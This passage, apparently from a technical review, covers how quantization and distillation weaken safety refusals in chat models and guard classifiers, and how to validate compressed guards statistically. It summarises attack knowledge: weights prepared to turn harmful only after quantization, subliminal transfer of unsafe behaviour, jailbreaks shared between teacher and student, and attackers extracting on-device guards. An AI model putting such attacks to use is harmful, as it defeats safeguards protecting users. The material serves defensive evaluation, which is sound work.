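The **shuffled-error** control keeps exactly the same errors within each group of 64 weights but assigns them to different weights. If the sizes of the individual errors were enough to explain the shifts, these builds would behave like the real one. For Qwen2.5-3B, their average shift is only +0.6 points. For Llama, it is −4.8 points, almost half the real shift, so this control is less conclusive there.

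The **Gaussian error** control replaces the rounding errors with random noise that keeps only their overall size in each row of the matrix. Compliance rises by an average of 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 2.5 for Llama, so error size alone doesn't explain the change in refusal. One draw raised Llama's compliance by 6.5 points, which shows that random noise can also change refusal, in a direction that is hard to predict. With only one draw, Kaya could have reached the wrong conclusion.

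**Reversed error.** This build moves every weight by the same amount as real rounding, but in the opposite direction. The estimated shift changes sign in both models, whereas general damage should shift the real and reversed builds the same way. Neither reversed shift is clearly different from zero, but both are clearly different from the real build's. Half the difference between the real and reversed shifts is the part that depends on the error's sign, +4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.0 for Llama. Half their sum is the part that doesn't, +1.6 and −3.3 points. Up to a third of Llama's shift could therefore be a general response to disturbing the weights.

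When the rounding error is scaled, the shift in refusal grows roughly in proportion to it, as it should if the error causes the shift. With half the real error, Llama complied 5.8 points less often, while its ability to predict text barely changed. A developer who checks only text prediction would probably miss the shift.

A simple approximation accounts for most of these results. Suppose refusal has a sensitivity sᵢ to each weight, positive or negative, and rounding changes that weight by eᵢ. Then

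shift ≈ s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + s₃e₃ + …

With random errors, the terms mostly cancel. Real rounding errors can happen to line up with the sensitivities and give a larger sum. That sum changes sign if the errors are reversed and doubles if they are doubled. Another rounding method produces different errors, and so a different sum, even at the same bit width. Kaya compared two builds of Qwen2.5-3B that both use 5.00 bits per weight. The mlx-lm build with groups of 32 shifted by +4.1 points, while the Q4_K_M build showed no clear shift (−1.2 points).

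The case is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama. Llama also complied less often after rounding with GPTQ and with MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format whose errors are almost unrelated to the default method's. Together with the shuffled builds, this suggests that Llama may refuse more often under several kinds of rounding-like error. Kaya's decision rule pools the shuffled and Gaussian builds, and their average of −1.1 points for Llama hides the difference between them. The experiment also used only six random draws per model.

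*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rougher comparison of rounding and random noise on a larger model, Llama-3-8B. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the success rate of harmful requests from 10.7% to 21.0%. The strongest random noise added to the weights raised it only to 16.7%, even though it damaged text prediction far more than rounding did. Strong noise in the activations raised it to as much as 25.7%. The paper didn't match the sizes of the disturbances, but its results for the weights also suggest that general damage is a poor guide to lost refusals.

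Earlier work cited by Kaya shows that an attacker can prepare a model's weights so that it behaves well at full precision and harmfully only once quantized. Testing the full-precision model therefore can't show that the quantized version is safe.

### First tokens, the refusal direction and safety neurons

The controls show that the pattern of the rounding errors matters, but they don't show what it changes inside the model. One proposed explanation draws on a finding Kaya takes from Qi and colleagues, that refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply, so a small change there can decide everything that follows. This fits Llama, whose shift disappeared once Kaya supplied the opening of the reply. Qwen2.5-3B's shift appears after those first tokens, where the remaining tendency to refuse is weak and may be easier to erode. A guard makes its decision with its first token, so it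 cannot correct an error later.

Another possible cause is a change in the refusal direction, though Kadadekar found the direction almost unchanged in quantized models. Kaya reports that *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) found the same for 8-bit and AWQ builds. A prompt's position along the direction can still change. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 4-bit build moved the average position 0.80 units towards compliance, and the reversed error moved it 0.13 units the other way.

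That position didn't predict behaviour well, though. One Gaussian build moved it by 0.66 units without making Qwen2.5-3B more compliant. In Llama, doubling the error moved the position towards compliance but caused the largest drop in compliance. A guard developer doesn't need such an indirect measure, because the difference between the guard's scores for "unsafe" and "safe" directly determines its decision.

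Rounding could also damage the neurons that matter most for safety more than it damages others. Kadadekar found extra rounding error in these neurons, but builds that kept their refusals had just as much. Guards probably have such neurons too, since their task is to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The extra error might contribute to a guard's mistakes, but measuring it is unlikely to show which builds are unsafe.

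### Decision margins

Margins are the mechanism that carries over most directly to guards. A guard's margin is the score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe", and at a threshold of 0.5 its verdict changes when the margin crosses zero. Shewale and colleagues treat rounding as random noise added to the margin, which gives

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

Here m is the original margin, σ is the standard deviation of the change in margin caused by rounding, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.5, a decision with a margin of 0.25 has a 31% chance of flipping, and one with a margin of 1 has a 2.3% chance. Xu and colleagues use the same formula for refusals when the key-value cache is quantized.

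In the reward models, at least 89% of the decisions that flipped had margins below 2σ. The share of all decisions with margins that small fell from 24.9% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% in one with 8 billion. This may be why the smaller models changed more of their decisions, and small guard models could be fragile for the same reason.

The formula was less reliable for language models that judge two replies by answering "A" or "B", a format much closer to a guard's. For one 4-bit build, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. A developer should therefore count a guard's flips directly.

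Studies disagree about how rounding moves margins. Wu and colleagues, whom Kaya cites, propose that it shrinks them. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined next-token choices in 19 models and found that compression moved close decisions towards the boundary about as often as away from it. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) studied a 421-million-parameter classifier that chooses among named options in one pass, and found that rounding adds an offset to the margins instead of shrinking them.

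For a guard, these possibilities have different consequences:

- **Shrinkage** alone flips nothing at a threshold of 0.5, because a positive margin stays positive. At a threshold of 0.7, which corresponds to a margin of 0.85, a prompt with a margin of 1.0 would drop to 0.8 after 20% shrinkage and pass.
- **An offset** is the uniform shift described earlier, which a new threshold can correct.
- **Random changes** flip decisions in both directions, and no threshold can undo them. They still reduce recall if most harmful prompts start on the "unsafe" side, since more prompts can then cross to "safe" than the other way.

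A developer can see how rounding changed the margins by plotting the build's margins against the original model's. A slope below 1 indicates shrinkage, a line that misses the origin indicates an offset, and scatter around the line indicates random changes.

Khan and Tiwari's classifier also changed far more decisions on unfamiliar inputs. Rounding its weights to 4 bits in groups changed 4.3% of decisions on data like its training data and 21.4% on public benchmark questions. The classifier was close to guessing on those questions, so many of its margins were probably small. A guard could also be close to guessing on a new style of attack, in which case rounding could change more of its decisions.

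Their results also show that quantizing to 8 bits isn't always safe. One common 8-bit conversion changed 30% of decisions, and one type of layer caused nearly all of those changes. Keeping that layer at full precision reduced the share of changed decisions to 2.9%.

The rounding method can determine whether a model becomes easier or harder to fool. Shewale and colleagues gave reward models 1,260 maths problems with persuasive wrong answers. Simple 4-bit rounding made the models below 8 billion parameters easier to fool, with 146 correct choices becoming wrong and 54 wrong ones becoming right. A different 4-bit format made a second family of models harder to fool. The test was static because a separate language model generated the wrong answers without fitting them to any build.

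### Repairs and their costs

Some methods try to restore refusals after quantization. *Q-resafe* runs the same prompts through the original and the quantized model, then trains the quantized model to prefer the original's replies to its own. It updates only the weights that seem most important for safety, ranked by the size of weight times gradient. The table shows results for a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat. Before quantization, the model's attack success rate was 0.3%.

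| Share of weights updated | Attack success rate | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

The repair requires few resources and works well on these requests, but it involves 60% of the weights, which is not a small set. The starting rate of 42.2% also seems to reflect more than rounding damage, since it is almost exactly the rate for the paper's QLoRA build, which combines 4-bit weights with extra fine-tuning.

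A second version of Q-resafe requires no training and keeps the safety-critical weights at 16 bits. With random sampling at a temperature of 0.95, attacks succeeded 29.8% of the time against the original model, 37.1% against the AWQ build and 30.6% against the repaired one. This supports the idea that errors in particular weights cause some of the increase in attack success, although a stricter test would also keep an equal number of randomly chosen weights at 16 bits. The repaired model also needs more memory. If it keeps 60% of its weights at 16 bits, the paper's default, it averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, almost three times the size of a 4-bit model.

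Alignment-aware quantization builds the safety goal into the rounding step. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, adjust the model before rounding to minimize

loss = KL(aligned ‖ quantized) − α · KL(pre-trained ‖ quantized)

The first term pulls the quantized model towards the aligned one. The second pushes it away from the model as it was before safety training, using only the 500 tokens on which those two models differ most. The method uses 128 samples of ordinary text and no safety data. The table shows accuracy on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, with both weights and activations at 4 bits.

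| Model | Original | Best earlier method | With the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama 2-7B | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

The method takes slightly longer, at 26 minutes instead of 22 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The gains are modest, and Qwen2-7B's could easily be noise, since changing α alone moved Llama 3.1-8B's score by up to 2 points. SafetyBench measures whether a model knows what is safe more than whether it refuses. Wee and colleagues also report better resistance to jailbreaks, but only for Qwen2-7B. *Q-realign* (2026) proposes a related method that preserves the activations of harmless prompts during quantization and pushes the activations of harmful prompts away from them.

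A developer can also make the original model more robust before rounding it. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then a short stage that tests random changes to the weights and adjusts the model to withstand them. After 4-bit rounding, harmful requests succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 21.0% without either stage. The ordinary training accounted for all of that gain, though the second stage lowered another measure, based on refusal phrases, from 13.7% to 10.0%. Together, the two stages took about 22 minutes and made the unrounded model somewhat worse at predicting text.

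All these experiments repaired chat models. Adapting the repairs to a guard could be simpler, because a developer can train directly on the margin between "safe" and "unsafe" instead of judging whole replies. But a repair that only pushes harmful prompts towards "unsafe" could also raise false alarms, much as 4-bit Llama refused more of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks.

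## Experiments on distilling aligned chat models

Quantization changes an aligned model's weights only slightly, whereas distillation trains the student further. If the student already refuses harmful requests, this training can weaken its existing refusals while it learns the teacher's. Most of the experiments below start from such a student, so their results combine both effects.

### Training on a safer teacher's refusals

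Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to make three chat models safer by training them to imitate a safer one. The teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, which gave unsafe replies to only 3.1% of the test prompts. It answered about 28,000 safety-related prompts in ten languages, and the students learned to reproduce its text with an ordinary cross-entropy loss, because o1-mini's token probabilities aren't available. The researchers trained the students with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them, in this case about 0.5% of the parameters.

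GPT-4o judged the models' replies to a fixed list of 3,150 other prompts. English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali appear in both the training and test data, while Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese appear only in the test data. The table shows the share of replies it judged unsafe.

| Student | Before | After, main run | After, average of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 19.7% |
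| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 12.4% |

Gemma got much worse and Qwen slightly worse, but Llama's unsafe replies didn't increase on average. (The paper gives Llama's average as 12.73%, but the four runs average 12.37%, so two digits were probably swapped.) In three of those runs, Llama's share of safe replies still fell from 77% to about 71%, because more replies were garbled or irrelevant.

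Gemma became less safe in every group of languages. Its share of unsafe replies rose from 2.9% to 16.9% in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and from 7.2% to 25.3% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Qwen's largest rise, from 8.0% to 14.1%, was in the latter group. Part of that rise seems to come from better language skills, since Qwen wrote fewer garbled replies and more unsafe ones in Swahili and Javanese.

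The unsafe share also rose in larger models, from 4.8% to 11.6% in Gemma 3-12B and from 3.2% to 11.6% in Llama 2-13B, so small size can't be the whole explanation. LoRA can't be the whole explanation either, because training all of Gemma 2-2B's weights still gave an unsafe share of 19.8%.

Zhang and colleagues propose three causes but directly tested only one, the teacher's "boundary" refusals, which discuss a sensitive subject at length while staying just on the safe side. An AI judge classed 33% of the teacher's replies as boundary refusals and 57% as simple refusals. Students trained only on the simple refusals did much better. The unsafe share fell to 5.9% for Llama and 4.0% for Qwen, both below their starting levels, but still rose to 12.0% for Gemma.

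This supports the explanation, but the filter also removed the remaining 10% of replies, including any in which the teacher had complied with a harmful request. A student trained on a random sample of the same size would have been a useful control.

They also argue that students amplify the teacher's own weaknesses, but no experiment tests this. Their evidence for general forgetting is a drop in maths accuracy, for example from 70% to 63% in Llama. But Llama's maths accuracy was just as low after training on simple refusals, when its share of unsafe responses had halved. Forgetting that lowers maths accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily reduce refusals.

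A distilled guard that learns only verdicts, as HarmAug's student did, avoids the problem of boundary refusals, but its training data can still include wrong verdicts from the teacher.

### Distilling on harmless tasks

Students can also become less likely to refuse harmful requests when their training data contains nothing about safety. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three chat models into smaller ones from the same families, using about 11,000 harmless instructions. The loss gave equal weight to cross-entropy on the reference answers and Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher's token probabilities.

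They compared two formats for the same data. One was a chat template, which wraps each message in special markers that show who is speaking, and the other presented the instruction as plain text. Every student received the test prompts in its chat template. The table shows the share of harmful requests each student fulfilled. The last column is for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data without a teacher.

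| Student | Test set | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat template | No teacher, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |
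| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

Distillation with the chat template did more damage than distillation on plain text in all six rows. But ordinary fine-tuning with the chat template did about as much damage in Qwen, and slightly more in Gemma on SORRY-Bench. Much of the loss therefore comes from further training on harmless chats, with or without a teacher.

Llama's 29.8% after plain-text training may be an outlier. With two variants of the distillation loss, plain-text training gave about 12.5%, almost the same as before training, while the chat template still gave about 26%.

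Plain-text training also protects less than it appears to in the table. When Budathoki and colleagues sent the test prompts as plain text too, the plain-text Qwen student fulfilled 57.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 54.1% for the chat-template student and 44.9% for the original. Some of the apparent safety therefore depends on training in one format and testing in another, and an attacker who has the model file can choose the format.

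Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template matters more than the teacher's, but their results suggest that it matters more whether the two match. On HarmBench, Llama's rate was 39.8% when both used the chat template, 13.4% when only the student did, and 11.4% when only the teacher did. They don't report how well the students with mismatched templates learned the task, so those students may have stayed safe because they learned less.

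Distilling with the chat template also changed the refusal direction far more than quantization, which had left it almost intact. The direction's cosine similarity to the original fell to 0.53 in Gemma and 0.54 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 in both after plain-text training.

All these student models were trained with LoRA on data that covered only general instructions, and AI judges scored all the replies. None of the attacks were tailored to a student model.

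### Training on the student's own text

In both studies, the students learned from text they had not generated. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token, so the teacher corrects the student in contexts the student itself produces.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compared the two approaches using a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher whose safety training had begun during pre-training. The on-policy student, which was the same size, came closest to the teacher's robustness and kept most of its usefulness. The student trained on the teacher's text could be less robust than a model with ordinary safety training and no such teacher.

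Students trained on-policy can also avoid some of the teacher's faults. *SafeSteer* (2026) adjusted the teacher's internal activations until it refused almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. In all four models tested, the students learned from this teacher without picking up its over-refusal.

### Hidden traits and shared weaknesses

A teacher can also pass on unsafe behaviour through data that looks harmless. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports this for teachers whose safety was deliberately weakened, and recommends adversarial testing after distillation, especially if teacher and student share a base architecture. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found the same effect in agents, models that act through software tools. Unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 points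 in one setting despite filtered training data, and by 20.0 points over a control in another. The results varied a lot between training runs. Ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the student's scores on them stayed close to normal.

Even when the teacher is a normal aligned model, distillation can give the two models more weaknesses in common. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how similarly 20 open chat models represent text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that a model represents most similarly, then compared these lists between models:

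similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either model

Among the 380 ordered pairs of models, those with high similarity always shared many weaknesses. Pairs with low similarity sometimes did too.

Angell and colleagues then trained three students on harmless replies from teachers in other model families. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the lists shared about 59 prompts out of 100 instead of 44. After this training, prompts that got past the student worked on the teacher more often, whether they came from a fixed list of attacks or were fitted to the student. Distillation within a family barely changed similarity, probably because those models already had so much in common.

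If an attacker extracts a distilled guard from a user's device, some of the blind spots they find may also exist in its teacher, which could still be protecting a server. How often this happens for guards is unknown. A guard's student might share more weaknesses with its teacher because it directly copies the teacher's verdicts on harmful prompts, or fewer because it often has a different architecture. The overlap is unlikely to be complete, since the distilled sentiment classifiers resisted many of the attacks that had fooled their teacher.

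Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers because they are separate from the chat model. That separation protects less if attackers have a close copy of the classifier. For a second check on a server, a developer who ships a distilled guard would do better to use a guard from another model family, trained on different data, than to reuse the teacher.

### A guard distilled into a soft prompt

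Researchers at Qualcomm used distillation so that a phone wouldn't need a separate guard model. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, the teacher is a chat model combined with Llama Guard 3-1B, which replaces unsafe replies with a stock refusal. The student is the same chat model with a soft prompt, a set of 100 trained vectors placed before the user's message. The chat model's 4-bit weights don't change.

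For each training prompt, the chat model writes a reply y, and the guard gives a probability a that the reply is safe. If q is the probability that the student assigns to a text, the loss is

loss = −a · min(0, log q(y) − log a) − (1 − a) · min(0, log q(refusal) − log(1 − a))

Suppose the guard gives a reply a 0.1 probability of being safe, and the student refuses with probability 0.3. The second term is then 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.3) = 0.99. Training raises the probability of refusal to 0.9, where the term becomes zero and the increase stops.

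The researchers derived this loss from the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. If the distance between student and teacher is 0.05 on some set of prompts, their rates of safe replies on that set can differ by at most 5 percentage points. The guarantee doesn't extend to prompts that an attacker chooses.

The experiments also included a loss based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The table shows how often versions of Llama 3.2-3B refused when given 2,000 safe prompts, and their accuracy on school maths problems when running on a phone.

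| Version | Safe prompts refused | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 27.3% | 52.2% |
| Chat model with guard | 35.9% | |
| Soft prompt, total variation | 36.1% | 49.6% |
| Soft prompt, Kullback–Leibler | 84.6% | 45.0% |

The two losses gave similar safety scores but differed in over-refusal, which a test with only harmful prompts would not have shown. The version trained with the total variation loss refused about as many safe prompts as the system it copied. It added 9% to the computation per token, compared with 39% for the separate guard.

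On HarmBench, this soft prompt raised the share of safe replies by about 20 points for Llama 3.2-3B and Gemma 2-2B, and it beat LoRA with the same number of trained parameters. But the judge was Llama Guard 3-8B, a larger model from the same family as the guard that supplied the training signal. When IBM's Granite Guardian judged the replies instead, the safe share rose only from 95.8% to 98.5% for Llama 3.2-3B, and from 92.3% to 98.3% for the 1B version. The student may partly have learned to produce replies that one family of guards rates as safe.

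Against a well-known role-play jailbreak, the share of safe replies rose from 37% to 77%. The researchers don't describe adapting this attack to the student, and they didn't test an attacker who uses the student's parameters.

### EASE for small models

In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues distilled reasoning about safety instead of bare refusals. They gave the teacher, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a harmful request and a written policy for that kind of harm, and the teacher wrote its reasoning and an answer. They discarded the answers that Llama Guard 3-8B classified as harmful, removed the policy from the remaining examples, and used cross-entropy loss to train students with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters to reproduce the reasoning and answer.

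A student trained this way reasons about every message, which is slow on a phone. Shi and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They looked for attack styles the original student failed to refuse, then trained the student to reason about those and to respond to harmless or plainly harmful requests without reasoning first.

The experiments compared EASE with two other training methods. One trains on refusals alone, using the same harmful prompts as EASE. The other is deliberative alignment, an earlier method that teaches a model to reason about safety before every answer. The table shows attack success on WildJailbreak, a fixed set of 2,000 disguised requests.

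| Student | Original | Refusals alone | Deliberative alignment | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.8% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.7% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 32.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 3.4% |

The second stage used training data from the same collection as the test, which could have inflated the result. That seems not to have happened, because the smallest student scored 6.5% without the second stage. The stage saved time by cutting the average answer on a set of ordinary questions from 272 tokens to 31.

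Shi and colleagues also used PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request in response to the target's replies. Its success rate fell from 36–42% on the original models to 0–2% with EASE. This was an adaptive test if they ran PAIR afresh against each student, but they don't say whether they did. All the percentages are even numbers, which suggests they used 50 requests. With so few, a true rate of about 6% could still produce a result of zero.

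The 14-billion-parameter teacher gave better results than larger ones, including the full DeepSeek-R1. This resembles the saturation seen in image classifiers. A 7-billion-parameter teacher gave worse results because its reasoning about safety was poorer.

### Unsafe behaviour that remains

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested the choice of teacher more widely, with seven teachers and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and a training procedure similar to the first stage of EASE. They found no simple relation between a teacher's size or safety and the safety of its student, so the advice to choose a smaller teacher doesn't hold in general. Training on reasoning from a very small teacher, with 1.5 billion parameters, also cut the general ability of a 14-billion-parameter student by about half.

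The students kept some unsafe behaviour from before distillation. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe reply got a safe one more than half the time. The student's internal activations were also closer to those of the original, undistilled model when its replies were unsafe. This suggests that distillation added a new way of responding without fully removing the old one.

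They used this pattern to choose among the eight replies, keeping the one whose activations differed most from the original model's. Compared with taking a single reply, this cut attack success by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the test set. Choosing at random made almost no difference. The method lowered maths accuracy by 8% and general knowledge scores by 11%. It also requires eight replies per message and access to both the original and distilled models, so it would be hard to run on a phone.

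Pathmanathan and Huang then ran PAIR against the original and distilled versions of two students:

| Student | Original | Distilled, one reply | Distilled, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 88% | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 18% | 18% |

Distillation alone made both models harder to attack, Qwen much more than Llama. Choosing among eight replies added almost no further protection, even though it had worked well on the fixed test sets. The distilled Llama still failed on about two thirds of the requests, far more than EASE reported for a Llama model three times the size. The gap can't be attributed to size alone, because the studies also used different teachers and training.

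## Validating a safeguard on the device

Developers usually evaluate a model at full precision and apply the result to the compressed copy. Ferrara writes that people rarely recheck the copy, even though it is the one the public uses. Guard models also lack a common evaluation standard, even when uncompressed, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*.

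A reasonable test of a compressed guard has six steps:

1. Compare the build with the original on the same prompts, and use an 8-bit build as a reference for harmless churn.
2. Report recall at a fixed false positive rate for each hazard and language.
3. Test with fresh attack prompts.
4. Have a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) adapt its attacks to the build, and separately to the original.
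5. Test the guard and the chat model together.
6. Repeat the tests after every change of file or runtime.

### What exactly to test

A guard's behaviour depends on the model file, the runtime (the program that runs the model), the runtime's settings and the chat template. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran the same models in six runtimes. Jailbreak success against DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B differed by 8.9 points between the best and worst runtime, while Llama 3.1 8B was robust in all of them. A single setting can do more damage. Xu and colleagues used one common runtime to store Qwen2.5-7B's key-value cache in an 8-bit floating-point format. Their measure of flipped refusals reached 30.3%, about 150 times the figure for a simulated uniform 8-bit cache.

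Switching runtimes can also change the model file. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026) notes that Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, loads its own GGUF copy of the weights. The paper counts any resulting difference as part of the effect of choosing Ollama, which is the right approach for someone deciding what to ship.

Two files with the same quantization label can differ. In *QuantiBias*, builds labelled "3-bit" stored 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether GGUF builds could still define words. At Q4_K_M, every build with at least a billion parameters held up except one publisher's version of Llama 3.2-1B, which lost 5%. The paper also warns that unusable 2-bit builds can ship without any notice, and suggests a quick check on 100 common words or on text prediction. This check can identify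 a broken file before the longer tests begin, but it can't show that a working file is safe.

Template errors are easy to make and hard to notice. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sends difficult items to a larger guard, and a later version of the paper corrects two errors in its code. When an item had a prompt but no reply, the code could add a reply reading "None", and the guard then judged that word instead of the user's message. About 70% of the training examples had no reply. The other error duplicated the token that marks the start of the text. Removing the duplicate lowered the small guard's average F1 from 0.680 to 0.672, so a wrong template can score slightly better than the right one. A developer should therefore compare the exact tokens the phone app sends with those in the official template.

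### The paired test and the non-inferiority margin

In a paired test, the original and the build receive the same n harmful prompts. Let L be the number that only the original flags (losses) and G the number that only the build flags (gains). Recall drops by (L − G) / n, and churn is (L + G) / n.

Suppose 25 of 250 verdicts change, with 17 losses and 8 gains, so recall falls by 3.6 points. If each change were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so a conventional test finds no significant difference. Shipping the build on that basis would be a mistake, because the same data are compatible with a loss of almost 7 points.

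A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the build. Before testing, the developer chooses a margin, the smallest loss of recall that would be unacceptable. The build passes only if the data rule out a loss that large. With a one-sided error rate of 5%, the approximate condition is

(L − G) / n + 1.645 · √(churn / n) < margin

With 17 losses and 8 gains, the left side is 3.6 + 3.3 = 6.9 points, so the build fails at a margin of 5. With 13 losses and 12 gains, it is 0.4 + 3.3 = 3.7 points, so the build passes, although 25 verdicts changed in both cases.

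Kaya used an equivalence margin of ±5 points for chat models. When Llama 3.2-3B continued a compliant opening, the AI judge's labels gave a range of −3.0 to +3.0 points for the 4-bit build's shift, which is inside the margin. Human labels gave an estimate of only +0.7 points, but the range of −9.1 to +10.7 was too wide to establish that the builds were equivalent.

*QuantiBias* uses the opposite rule, failing a build if its answers get worse by at least 3 points and the confidence interval excludes zero. That rule is fine for finding biased builds but poor for approving a safeguard, because almost any build would pass a small test with wide intervals.

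The right margin depends on how good the original is. If the original guard misses 7% of harmful prompts, a 5-point margin could let the compressed version miss nearly 12%. A developer who wouldn't accept that needs a smaller margin and many more test prompts.

The 8-bit build helps to interpret churn. If it changes nearly as many verdicts as the 4-bit build, without a net loss, most of the churn is probably not specific to 4-bit rounding. In Kaya's chat models, churn was roughly twice as high at 4 bits as at 8 bits. The 8-bit build also needs checking against the original, since 8-bit conversions can go wrong.

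If the original model does not fit on the phone, the developer can run both it and the compressed build on a server, then run the build again on the phone. If the build's verdicts differ between the server and the phone, the runtime or hardware is probably responsible. Differences between the original and the build on the server are probably due to compression.

### How many prompts are enough

The number of harmful prompts needed is approximately

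n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · churn / margin² ≈ 6.18 · churn / margin²

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% error rate. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, so a build with no true loss passes four times out of five. If 10% of verdicts differ, ruling out a 5-point loss takes 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 250 prompts, and ruling out a 2-point loss takes about 1,550.

| Churn | 5-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
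|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 125 | 775 | 3,100 |
| 10% | 250 | 1,550 | 6,200 |
| 20% | 500 | 3,100 | 12,400 |

These figures apply to a build with no true loss. A build that truly loses 1 point has 4 points left under a 5-point margin, so it would need about 390 prompts instead of 250 for the same chance of passing.

Public test sets are often too small for this. The six that Lee and colleagues used for *SafeRoute* each contain between 78 and 754 harmful items, too few to rule out a 2-point loss at 10% churn. Harmless prompts need a separate, similar calculation, with the margin set on false alarms.

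A guard that catches all 300 harmful prompts in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in 300 independent prompts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which at p = 1% is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%. A 1% miss rate would mean about 100 misses per 10,000 harmful prompts. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a miss.

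Even that calculation assumes the prompts are independent. Suppose the 300 prompts use only ten disguises, with 30 requests in each, and the guard either catches every request in a disguise or misses them all. The test then has only ten independent trials, and a perfect score is consistent with the guard missing up to 26% of disguises.

### Hazards, languages and fresh attacks

After setting the threshold on the build's own scores, the developer should report recall separately for each hazard and language, because losses can be several times larger in one group than on average. Artificial Analysis goes part of the way for uncompressed guards. It reports recall alongside specificity, the share of safe content a guard allows, and uses each guard's native template where there is one. But it scores each guard's ordinary verdicts, so the false positive rates differ from guard to guard. Its speed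 tests ran on data-centre processors and say little about phones. (NVIDIA, whose own guards are in the comparison, was a partner in the work.)

Requiring a build to pass in every group makes it harder for a good build to pass. Llama Guard 3 has 14 hazard categories. If a build with no true loss has an 80% chance of passing each category and the results are independent, it passes all 14 only about 4% of the time. With 10% churn and a 5-point margin, testing about 630 prompts per category would raise its chance of passing each category to 99% and its chance of passing all 14 to 87%.

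That comes to about 8,800 prompts. Spread evenly over nine languages, they would give 980 per language, which is plenty, but only 70 for each hazard in each language. A guard that no longer recognized fraud in Thai, for example, could still pass. A developer with a limited budget might run the formal test on the larger groups and check the smaller ones for large drops to investigate.

The attack prompts should be new to both the guard and its teacher, because Young found that a guard can do much worse on new prompts than on public ones. Rewording public prompts may not be enough. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases of one example could end up in both their training and validation data, so the validation set wasn't fully independent. A fresh set needs new requests and new ways of disguising them, and it stays fresh only while the developer keeps it out of later training.

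### Attacks fitted to the build

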